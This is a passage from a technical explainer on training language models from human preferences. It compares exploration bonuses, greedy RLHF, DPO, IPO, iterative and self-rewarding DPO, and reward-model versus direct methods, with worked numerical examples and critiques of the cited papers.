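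These recommendations serve different purposes. Labelling a close or uncertain pair can improve the reward model, while a pair with a clear difference gives the policy a good response to imitate and a bad one to avoid. Asghari and colleagues' method uses both kinds of pair. It requests labels for the most uncertain pairs, then trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

Careful selection may also be unnecessary if a strong policy already writes varied responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests this for repeated training with DPO by comparing random selection with a two-stage rule under the same labelling budget. The rule selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward. The paper also cites earlier findings that simple baselines can be competitive when the underlying model is strong.

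### Responses the policy almost never writes

All these rules choose among responses that the policy has already written. Suppose people would prefer a checklist to any other reply to the presenter, but only 1 in 1,000 of the policy's replies is a checklist. The chance of getting at least one checklist in 200 replies is then 18%. If none appears, labellers can't show the reward model that it undervalues checklists.

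Training can make the problem worse. If the reward model mistakenly scores the checklist 0.5 below the usual replies and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy under the training objective will write the checklist about once in 150,000 attempts. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* cites a theoretical result that the number of comparisons needed under ordinary sampling can grow exponentially with 1/β.

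A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were about as good as the data allow. Trying the option benefits the policy if the option is good, and otherwise produces feedback that lowers its estimated value.

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* explains in detail, applies this idea without measuring uncertainty directly. It fits the reward model by minimising

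loss(r) − α · J*(r)

where α sets the strength of the bonus and J*(r) is the highest value of the training objective that any policy could reach if the scores r were correct. When two sets of scores fit the labels about equally well, the bonus favours the more promising one.

There is a complication, because adding 10 to every score would raise J* without changing any prediction. VPO therefore subtracts the average score of a fixed "calibration" policy, π_cal. The bonus can then be written in terms of the policy alone. For the policy π_r that maximises the objective, r(x, y) − β ln[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] has the same value for every response to a prompt. This value is also the maximum of the objective before calibration. Averaging it over the calibration policy's responses and subtracting their average score leaves

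J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ ln π_r(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x) ]

where E_cal is an average over prompts and the calibration policy's responses. The bonus therefore pushes the policy away from responses that the calibration policy tends to write, and frees probability for others.

Theorists judge such methods by their regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. If the true score is a weighted sum of known features, VPO's regret grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But this bound also contains the factor e^(2R + R/β), where R is a limit on the size of the reward weights, and this factor is about 163,000 when R is 1 and β is 0.1.

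### When a bonus leads to the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan (2025) use an example with three responses in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* to show that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness. Response A has a true score of 1, while B and C have a score of 0. The reference model writes each of them equally often, and the calibration policy always writes A.

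Suppose the first comparison happens to be between B and C. The bonus then favours B and C, because their scores relative to A are still uncertain. The policy writes almost only B and C, so labellers keep comparing them with each other, and these comparisons don't show how either compares with A. If scores can range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best possible objective for about 11,000 rounds.

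Comparing each new response with one from the fixed calibration policy would fix this example but can fail in others. If the calibration policy usually writes poor responses, the new response almost always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and use the current policy for calibration. Their regret bound has no exponential factor, but it covers only a single prompt with a finite number of responses and grows with the square of that number. A language model can write so many different responses that the bound is too large to be useful.

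*General Exploratory Bonus* identifies a different flaw in VPO's kind of bonus. It proves that without calibration, the bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. With several other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The paper proposes a family of bonuses that more strongly encourage responses the reference model rarely writes. In practice, it applies them only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred responses less likely.

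The new bonuses produced modest gains over three rounds, with another reward model supplying the labels. For a Mistral model, the win rate against the original model was 78.4% with DPO, 78.6% with VPO, and between 79.7% and 81.0% with the new bonuses. For a Llama model, it was 73.1% with DPO, 71.6% with VPO, and between 74.3% and 75.0% with the new bonuses.

The improvement was larger on problems where good responses were rare. The researchers removed mathematics problems that their starting model could solve within two attempts, then trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. The share of test problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 56.9% under DPO to about 62% with the bonus. This supports using a bonus when the policy seldom finds good responses, although the labels recorded whether answers were correct, not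 which responses people preferred.

### Exploring boldly but training cautiously

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) adds an "enhancer" policy to search for information separately from the choice of policy. The enhancer looks for responses that differ from the previous policy's in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered, and labellers then compare the two policies' responses.

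The main policy then trains cautiously. The method considers every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy π that maximises

min over r of [ J(π, r) − J(π_previous, r) ]

where J(π, r) is the policy's average score under reward model r. The new policy must therefore improve on the old one even under the least favourable plausible scores, whereas VPO assumes favourable ones. In practice, Jia approximates this by alternating updates to the policy and the reward model.

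With 9,600 new comparisons labelled by GPT-4, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to 57.1%, compared with 49.9% for repeated PPO training. Removing the enhancer lowered the final results, but replacing the cautious training with the usual sequence of fitting a reward model and then training the policy lowered them much more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from caution about the reward model's errors, with less from exploration. The benchmarks measured correct answers, so they do not show whether users would prefer the new policy.

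### Why greedy training may be enough

Other theoretical work suggests that training can work well without any bonus. Greedy methods follow the ordinary loop, sampling each new comparison from the latest policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that their regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. Going from 1,000 rounds to 1 million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. In the paper's experiments, greedy sampling performed about as well as more complicated methods.

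With a KL penalty, ordinary sampling always includes some exploration, because the best policy under the penalty never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model could write.

Kang (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* by measuring regret differently. The usual measure compares the whole policy with the best one, including the probabilities of second- and third-best responses. Kang's "temperature-zero" regret takes only the response that the reward model scores highest and measures how far its true score falls below that of the best response. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy training stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. The reward model can learn which response is best while the policy's other probabilities are still changing.

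The proof assumes that the set of possible reward models is suitably bounded and contains the true scores, and that training finds the best fit exactly. It also requires the best response to every prompt to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, which is hard to defend for open-ended requests, where two answers may differ by a single word. The measure also excludes the quality of the responses users receive while the policy is still learning. It assumes that someone can find the highest-scoring response among everything the reference model could write, whereas best-of-N sampling searches only N responses.

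Kang's bound, like VPO's, contains an exponential factor. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the bound on total regret includes a factor of e^80, or about 5 × 10^34. Actual regret could be far smaller, but a bound this large gives no practical assurance that greedy training will find a rare response.

Kang illustrates the theory with a simulation in which the policy chooses among six responses. Regret per round fell almost to zero well before the hundredth comparison. The simulation used penalty weights between 0.33 and 1, far above the 0.01 to 0.02 that Li and Yan cite as best for InstructGPT. The reference model also gave each response a one-in-six chance, so the simulation did not test the case that exploration bonuses address, where the reference model almost never writes the best response.

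## How do direct preference methods manage without a second model?

Direct methods train the policy with a loss that contains only the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) derives its loss from a formula that gives, for any set of scores, the policy that best balances score against the KL penalty. Rearranging the formula gives the scores for which a particular policy would be the best one. Developers can train the policy so that these implied scores fit the preference labels, which produces the policy that reinforcement learning would have aimed for.

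### From scores to the best policy

The training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given set of scores r, the policy that maximises it is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

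r(x, y) = β ln[ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective for one prompt leaves β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term is the same for every policy π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

Suppose only two replies to the panicking presenter are possible, and the reference model writes the warm one 9% of the time and the blunt one 91% of the time. The warm reply scores 0.3, the blunt one scores 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies 0.09 by e³, which gives 1.81, and leaves 0.91 as it is. Z is the sum of the two, 2.72, so the best policy writes the warm reply 66.5% of the time.

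Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens each. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy gradually.

### From the policy back to the scores

In the example, the warm reply's probability has risen from 9% to 66.5%, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 2. The blunt reply's log-ratio is −1, and ln Z is 1. Multiplying each log-ratio by β and adding β ln Z recovers the original scores, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the warm reply and −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 for the blunt one.

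The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Since β ln Z(x) is part of both scores, it cancels, and the predicted preference depends only on the two log-ratios:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β ln[π_r(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π_r(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

The quantity β ln[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a policy π_θ. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, every set of scores is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect the predictions or the best policy, so implicit rewards can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could.

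### The loss on one pair

Write y_w for the response the labeller chose and y_l for the one they rejected. The DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. If the labeller chose the warm reply, the policy in the example has the following loss:

| | Warm reply (chosen) | Blunt reply (rejected) |
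|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | +2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward, with β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gap between implicit rewards | 0.3 | |
| Predicted probability of the choice | 0.574 | |
| Loss | 0.554 | |

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693 for every pair. When β is small, the policy must change a lot to move the prediction away from 50%. With β = 0.1, a prediction of 70% requires the implicit rewards to differ by 0.847 and the log-ratios by 8.47, so the odds of the warm reply against the blunt one must rise about 4,800-fold.

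A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is proportional to β times the probability the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice, here 0.1 × 0.426. If the implicit rewards were swapped, that probability would be 0.574. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

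The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.554, even though the warm reply would then be less likely than under the reference model. The probability taken from both replies would go to other replies, which labellers may never have compared.

### What developers have to run

DPO needs the policy and a frozen reference model. For each pair of responses, the training program computes the log-probability of each response under both models. The reference model's values don't change, so developers can compute them once in advance. Training requires no new responses, separate scores or reinforcement learning.

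Ideally, the reference model is the supervised model that generated the responses in the dataset. Developers who use a public dataset often don't have that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* suggests first fine-tuning a model to imitate the chosen responses and using the result as the reference, so that the reference is closer to the original.

### How far the equivalence goes

The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but the match between DPO and RLHF does not depend on people's preferences following it. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that a policy's expected DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the scores for which that policy is best. If some finite set of scores minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the two methods therefore have the same best policy, even for circular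 preferences. DPO also has the problems that come from giving each response a single score. The proof applies to exact minima, so two networks trained for a limited time on limited data can end up with different policies.

The condition about finite scores often fails in real data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that DPO's loss on a recorded choice keeps falling as the policy favours the chosen response more, whereas the best RLHF policy may still favour the rejected one. If the true score gap in the two-reply example were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the best RLHF policy would write the warm reply only 42% of the time, because the reference model strongly favours the blunt one. DPO with a single label for the warm reply would push the policy above 42%.

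This conflict comes from having too few labels per pair. A score gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of people choose the warm reply, and with enough labels to reflect that proportion, DPO would reach the same 42%.

### A loss with a finite target

Even several labels may all agree by chance. If P* is 0.8 and three people judge the pair, they all choose the same response 52% of the time. DPO's loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy's probability of writing the other response approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty gets weaker as the labels become more one-sided.

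A reward model's score gaps could, in principle, also grow without limit, but developers stop training it long before that, so reinforcement learning balances the penalty against moderate scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation, which DPO lacks.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the average score with an average win rate:

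E[ P*(y ≻ y′ | x) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the fixed policy μ that generated the responses in the dataset, and τ is the weight of the penalty. "Identity" means the objective uses preference probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores convert them to log-odds, which makes raising a preference from 98% to 99% worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Under IPO, the second change is worth 17 times as much as the first.

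The best policy has the same form as before, with a response's average win rate in place of its score. A win rate is between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most 1/τ. If the dataset contains two responses equally often and one always wins, its average win rate is 75%, because half its opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time. The other response's win rate is 25%. Under the best policy, their log-ratios therefore differ by 0.5/τ, or 5 when τ is 0.1.

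IPO's loss for a recorded choice is the squared distance from this target:

loss = ( ln[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The warm and blunt replies have log-ratios of 2 and −1, a difference of 3, so the loss is 4. A difference of 7 would also give a loss of 4, but the next gradient step would then reduce the difference, whereas DPO would keep increasing it.

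When labels split 70 to 30 between two responses, 70% of them pull the difference towards +5 and 30% towards −5, so the average loss is lowest when the difference is 2. DPO's target is ln(0.7/0.3)/0.1, or 8.47. The table shows how often the best policy writes the more popular response if the reference model writes each response half the time.

| Labels | Method | Target difference, penalty weight 0.1 | Best policy, weight 0.1 | Best policy, weight 1 |
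|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for one response | IPO | 5 | 99.3% | 62.2% |
| All for one response | DPO | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 70 to 30 | IPO | 2 | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| 70 to 30 | DPO | 8.47 | 99.98% | 70.0% |

The same penalty weight has different effects in the two methods, because DPO weighs the penalty against log-odds and the other method weighs it against win rates. Setting β to about 0.42 would also give DPO a target of 2 for the divided labels, but no value of β gives it a finite target for the unanimous ones.

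Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked these predictions with policies that choose among three responses. In one test, the data contained a single comparison of each pair, and one response won both of its comparisons. The DPO policy learned to always choose that response at every penalty weight they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also reduced to zero the probability of a response that never won. These runs lasted 18,000 steps on a handful of comparisons, so they show where each loss eventually leads, but not how far an ordinary DPO run gets before it stops, which is much earlier. The researchers left tests on language models for later work.

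IPO's finite target also has a drawback. The target is a change from the reference model, and that change may be too small to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen even when the policy's IPO loss is zero. With τ at 0.1, it happens if the reference model makes the rejected response more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the chosen one. Such ratios are common between whole responses. If the chosen response has 25 extra tokens, each with a probability of 80%, those tokens alone make it about 265 times less likely.

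### When a low loss does not mean the right order

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove more generally, in *Mind the Gap*, that a loss close to the lowest attainable value does not guarantee that implicit rewards put most pairs of responses in the right order. Their result applies to models that have to give nearly equal scores to some very similar responses, as they argue neural networks do.

The proof uses a dataset with only one pair of responses, which are nearly synonymous, and labellers always choose the same one. Suppose no available model can separate their scores by more than 0.01. The best model then has a loss of 0.6882 and an error rate of 0%. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.6931, only 0.005 higher, but its error rate is 100% because a tie counts as an error. Making the responses more alike shrinks the difference in loss towards zero without changing the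 difference in error rate.

The result also applies to a separate reward model, which uses the same loss. It is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the loss in the example is never close to zero. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4% of the pairs can be in the wrong order. Mohri and Zhong give a related guarantee for finite datasets with consistent labels, where a model can separate every pair and enlarge the gaps freely. But when people divide 70 to 30, the average loss can't go below 0.611, and the same calculation allows up to 88% of pairs to be in the wrong order. The worst case also consists entirely of near-synonyms, whose order would matter little to users.

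Their remedy is to subtract a margin from the gap, as Meta did for Llama 2's reward model. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) sets the margin according to how different the two responses are:

loss = −ln σ( gap between implicit rewards − m · d(y_w, y_l) )

The distance d can come from a model that represents each response's meaning as a list of numbers, or from the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other. The factor m scales this distance. When m is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.3 has a loss of 0.974 if its distance is 0.8, but 0.563 if its distance is 0.02. Training therefore puts more weight on separating responses that differ more.

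A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly ordered the responses in held-out UltraFeedback pairs at these rates, averaged over five runs. SimPO is a direct method with a fixed margin and no reference model.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

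A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored about two points higher than its DPO version on another dataset, and an automatic judge preferred its responses 58.5% of the time. Margins that depend on distance therefore seem to help somewhat.

The paper's explanation for the gains is less well supported. Mohri and Zhong argue that a fixed margin teaches the model false differences between near-synonyms, and that SA-DPO avoids this by relaxing the margin. They tested this on 100 nearly identical pairs, where SA-DPO's loss fell to 0.003 while DPO's stopped at 0.17. But the gap between implicit rewards was about 6.3 under SA-DPO and 1.7 under DPO, so SA-DPO separated the near-synonyms more strongly. A positive margin can only raise the loss at a given gap, and DPO has no margin, so relaxing the margin cannot explain why SA-DPO's loss was lower than DPO's.

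Another experiment compared losses of different shapes on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with a margin of 1. Final accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic loss. Anthropic's reward model predicted only 67% to 74% of choices held back from training. Accuracy near 100% therefore probably measures how closely the model fits its training labels, including the accidental ones.

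### Iterative DPO brings back a judge

DPO's dataset goes out of date as the policy changes, just as a reward model's does. In iterative DPO, the latest policy generates new responses, a judge labels pairs of them, and DPO trains the policy on the new labels.

Direct preference methods don't need a reward model to compute the loss, but iterative versions still use one to label the policy's new responses unless people label every round. Xu and colleagues used an existing reward model for this. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) and *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also use a second model to label responses.

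When a reward model only labels pairs, instead of supplying scores to reinforcement learning, the policy receives no information about the size of the difference between two responses. Scores of 3 and 1 produce the same label as scores of 1.1 and 1. The policy still learns from the reward model's mistakes about which response is better. If the reward model favours long answers, it will tend to label the longer response as preferred, and the policy will learn to write more. Iterative length-regularised DPO adds a penalty on length to counter this.

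If developers reset the reference model to the latest policy in each round, the changes accumulate. Suppose the judge's preferences correspond to fixed score gaps and each round reaches the exact optimum. T rounds then produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by T. In the two-reply example, the policy would write the warm reply 66.5% of the time after one round, 97.6% after two and 99.9% after three. Extra rounds can therefore appear to improve the policy when they have only weakened the penalty.

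The result also depends on where the responses come from, especially with IPO, because a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's exact solution to separate the effect of sampling from that of the reference model, and to study loops in which a policy's output affects its next training data.

Such a loop could keep rotating among the warm, blunt and checklist replies because the preferences among them are circular. Two-thirds of people prefer warm to blunt, two-thirds prefer blunt to checklist, and two-thirds prefer checklist to warm. If 80% of the sampled replies are blunt and 10% are each of the others, the warm reply has the highest average win rate, 62%, and the checklist has the lowest, 38%. IPO then favours the warm reply over the checklist, although most people prefer the checklist to the warm reply. If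 the next policy mostly writes warm replies, the checklist will have the highest win rate in the following round. A retrained reward model can similarly alternate between favouring long and short answers.

### When the policy labels its own responses

A policy trained with DPO already contains an implicit reward, so developers can use that reward to judge new responses. They sample responses, compute the log-ratio of each one's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and label the response with the higher value as the winner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this method, which removes the need for an external judge between rounds.

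These labels contain no new information about what people want. Suppose the program draws each label at random with the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If the original reference model stays in place, the policy already fits the labels exactly, so further training has nothing to correct. If the latest policy becomes the reference, the second round repeats the change made by the first and raises the probability of the warm reply from 66.5% to 97.6%. Always labelling the response with the higher implicit reward as preferred would change the policy even more. This can help if the first round learned the right preferences too weakly, but it also strengthens any mistakes.

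A language model's probabilities can serve as preference labels without a comparison to a reference model. *IPO* (2025), which is unrelated to identity preference optimisation, uses these probabilities to decide which response is better, then trains with DPO on these choices. The paper reports that the resulting models performed close to, and sometimes better than, models trained on a reward model's labels.

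Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of self-rewarding training, in which one language model both writes the responses and scores them. In their simplified version, the score of a response is its log-probability under the current policy, ln π_t(y | x), and the current policy is also the reference model. Applying the formula for the best policy gives

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

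so each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to one. If a policy writes three replies 40%, 35% and 25% of the time and β is 1, the proportions after each round are as follows:

| Rounds | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |

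Fu and colleagues count an update as a failure on a prompt if the new policy's most likely response has a probability of at most one-half. They measure the starting policy's lack of confidence by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. For the three replies, κ₀ is 2.5, but it can be much larger for long responses. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, κ₀ is about 38,000. In the worst case, the failure rate after one update from n samples is at least roughly proportional to √(κ₀/n), so a policy with a large κ₀ needs many samples.

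For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on how often the final policy lacks confidence in its top response. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, multiplied by

1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)

where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The second term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting policy.

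Their own definitions weaken this conclusion. The rounds that determine c include the starting point, so an unconfident initial policy makes c small and the first term large. Because 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀, the term that doesn't shrink is always at least as large as the one that does, and adding rounds can at most halve the bound.

The theory also doesn't measure agreement with people. Fu and colleagues say the early rounds make the policy consistent with itself rather than fit it to an outside preference. They also cite experiments in which log-probabilities worked better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That result is plausible where a model's most likely answer is usually correct. But if people preferred the third reply in the table, three rounds would reduce its probability from 25% to 1.7%, and the policy would still have improved by the theory's measure.

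## Does training a second model give better results than direct methods?

In controlled experiments, policies trained with a separate reward model usually beat policies trained by DPO on the same labels. This is puzzling because the derivation of DPO implies that both approaches produce the same policy under ideal conditions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do if the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy's implicit rewards, and if training finds the best fit in both cases. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover the possible responses poorly. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the best policy.

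A reward model also gets all its information about people's preferences from the labels, and the policy's new responses contain no further human judgements. Training a reward model can therefore lose information but can't add any. If it helps, the reason must be how training uses the data, how well the optimisation works, what the two models can represent or how they generalise.

### Separating the reward model from the fresh responses

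Most comparisons change two things at once. PPO and most versions of iterative DPO use a reward model and train on responses that the policy has just written, while ordinary DPO does neither. Either change could explain a better result.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the two changes separately. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on about 4,700 prompts from HH-RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral, rather than people, labelled the preferences and evaluated the final results.

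Zhang and colleagues used a reward model without collecting fresh responses. They trained it on the preference labels, then had it predict a preference probability for every pair in the same dataset. They then trained the policy with DPO's loss on a mixture of the original labels and these predictions, a mixture much like the softened labels in iterative data smoothing. They call this method distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O). It has lower variance than training on the labels alone, because a single label depends on which person judged the pair.

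One iterative version used the policy's own implicit reward to label its new responses, so it needed no separate reward model. Both iterative versions ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. The table gives average win rates against the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses.

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
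| Separate reward model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

The reward model adds 4.7 percentage points to the win rate with fixed responses and 5.9 with fresh ones. Fresh responses add 3.5 points without a reward model and 4.7 with one. Each change helps on its own, and neither accounts for the whole gap. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because DP3O trains on probabilities while iterative DPO only uses the reward model to pick a winner and a loser. When the iterative version also trained on probabilities, its win rate rose to 74.3%.

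On these figures, DP3O closes only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, although the abstract describes its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. The remaining gap is largest in comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, which DP3O beat 53% of the time and iterative DPO beat 61% of the time.

A reward model can also make things worse. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment after flipping some of the labels at random:

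| Share of labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Iterative DPO turns even uncertain predictions into definite labels, then trains the policy on them. At the highest noise level, its win rate was only 19% after the first round and kept falling. DP3O was less vulnerable because an uncertain prediction stays close to 50% and has little effect on the policy.

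The benefit of distillation was smaller in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, DP3O had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, with a Mistral model, and 19.3%, compared with 18.2%, with a Llama 3 model. The two methods tied on MT-Bench, another automatic benchmark. The DPO figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could account for some of DP3O's advantage.

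### Why fresh responses might help

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested several explanations for the gap. According to Swamy and colleagues, it concluded that training on the policy's own responses is what matters. They object that this leaves the mechanism unclear, since the labels for the new responses still come from a reward model trained on old comparisons.

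However, fresh responses contain information about the policy. If DPO has shifted probability towards responses outside the dataset, sampling from the policy reveals them, and training on correct reward model scores for them can reverse the shift. The reward model could in principle have scored the same responses earlier, but nobody can score every possible response in advance.

Swamy and colleagues studied the gap with Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same labels, starting from the same supervised model. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO's loss. The two versions used the same settings and number of gradient steps. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the researchers averaged the scores over three runs.

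The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the dataset. Further tests narrowed down the cause:

- **Starting from a finished DPO policy.** A round of online training improved the policy further, without new human labels. A second pass of DPO through the original labels, with the same total number of steps, did not do as well.
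- **Using more prompts.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. This counts against the idea that fresh pairs help simply because there are more of them to guide the optimisation.
- **Using a narrower dataset.** The original comparisons included summaries from many sources. When all the labelled summaries came from the supervised model, online training from that model only matched DPO. Another online round starting from the DPO policy still helped.

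In the narrow dataset, DPO and the first online round trained on summaries from the same model, so replacing the original labels with the reward model's labels brought no clear benefit. The benefit appeared once the policy had changed and the reward model could score the policy's new summaries. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a benefit on fixed responses, possibly because they used the reward model's probabilities instead of only which response it scored higher.

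Another explanation is that DPO limits the policy's drift from the reference model less effectively than reinforcement learning does. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole gap, because the online and offline versions they compared used the same loss and penalty. But the online version applied that loss to new responses that the policy was likely to produce, so the experiment doesn't rule this explanation out.

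### Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the difference between judging and writing. They give the example of a maze. A model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to choose the right direction at every junction.

If judging responses is easier than writing them, a few comparisons may be enough to find a simple reward that fits people's choices. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but would not be optimal for any simple reward. The advantage of training a second model should disappear with unlimited labels, which would determine the policy completely.

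This is compatible with the theorem that every policy has a matching implicit reward. A simple reward can correspond to a complicated policy, because the policy chooses one token at a time. A reward model can score a complete joke, but a policy has to give higher probability to opening words that are likely to lead to a good punchline. DPO must learn these probabilities from the labels, while reinforcement learning can estimate them from many scored attempts.

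If this explanation is right, a reward model should help less when writing is about as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point. They also tested it by measuring quality with ROUGE-L, which gives summaries higher scores for sharing words, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to score a summary can copy it, so writing is about as easy as judging. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

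Both results fit the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for differences in wording, which later experiments suggest implicit rewards handle poorly. In the ROUGE-L test, the learned reward model had no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have scored summaries inaccurately.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge the related claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts,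 the policy could score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

Razin and colleagues confirmed that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model failed to write any valid routes, but its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

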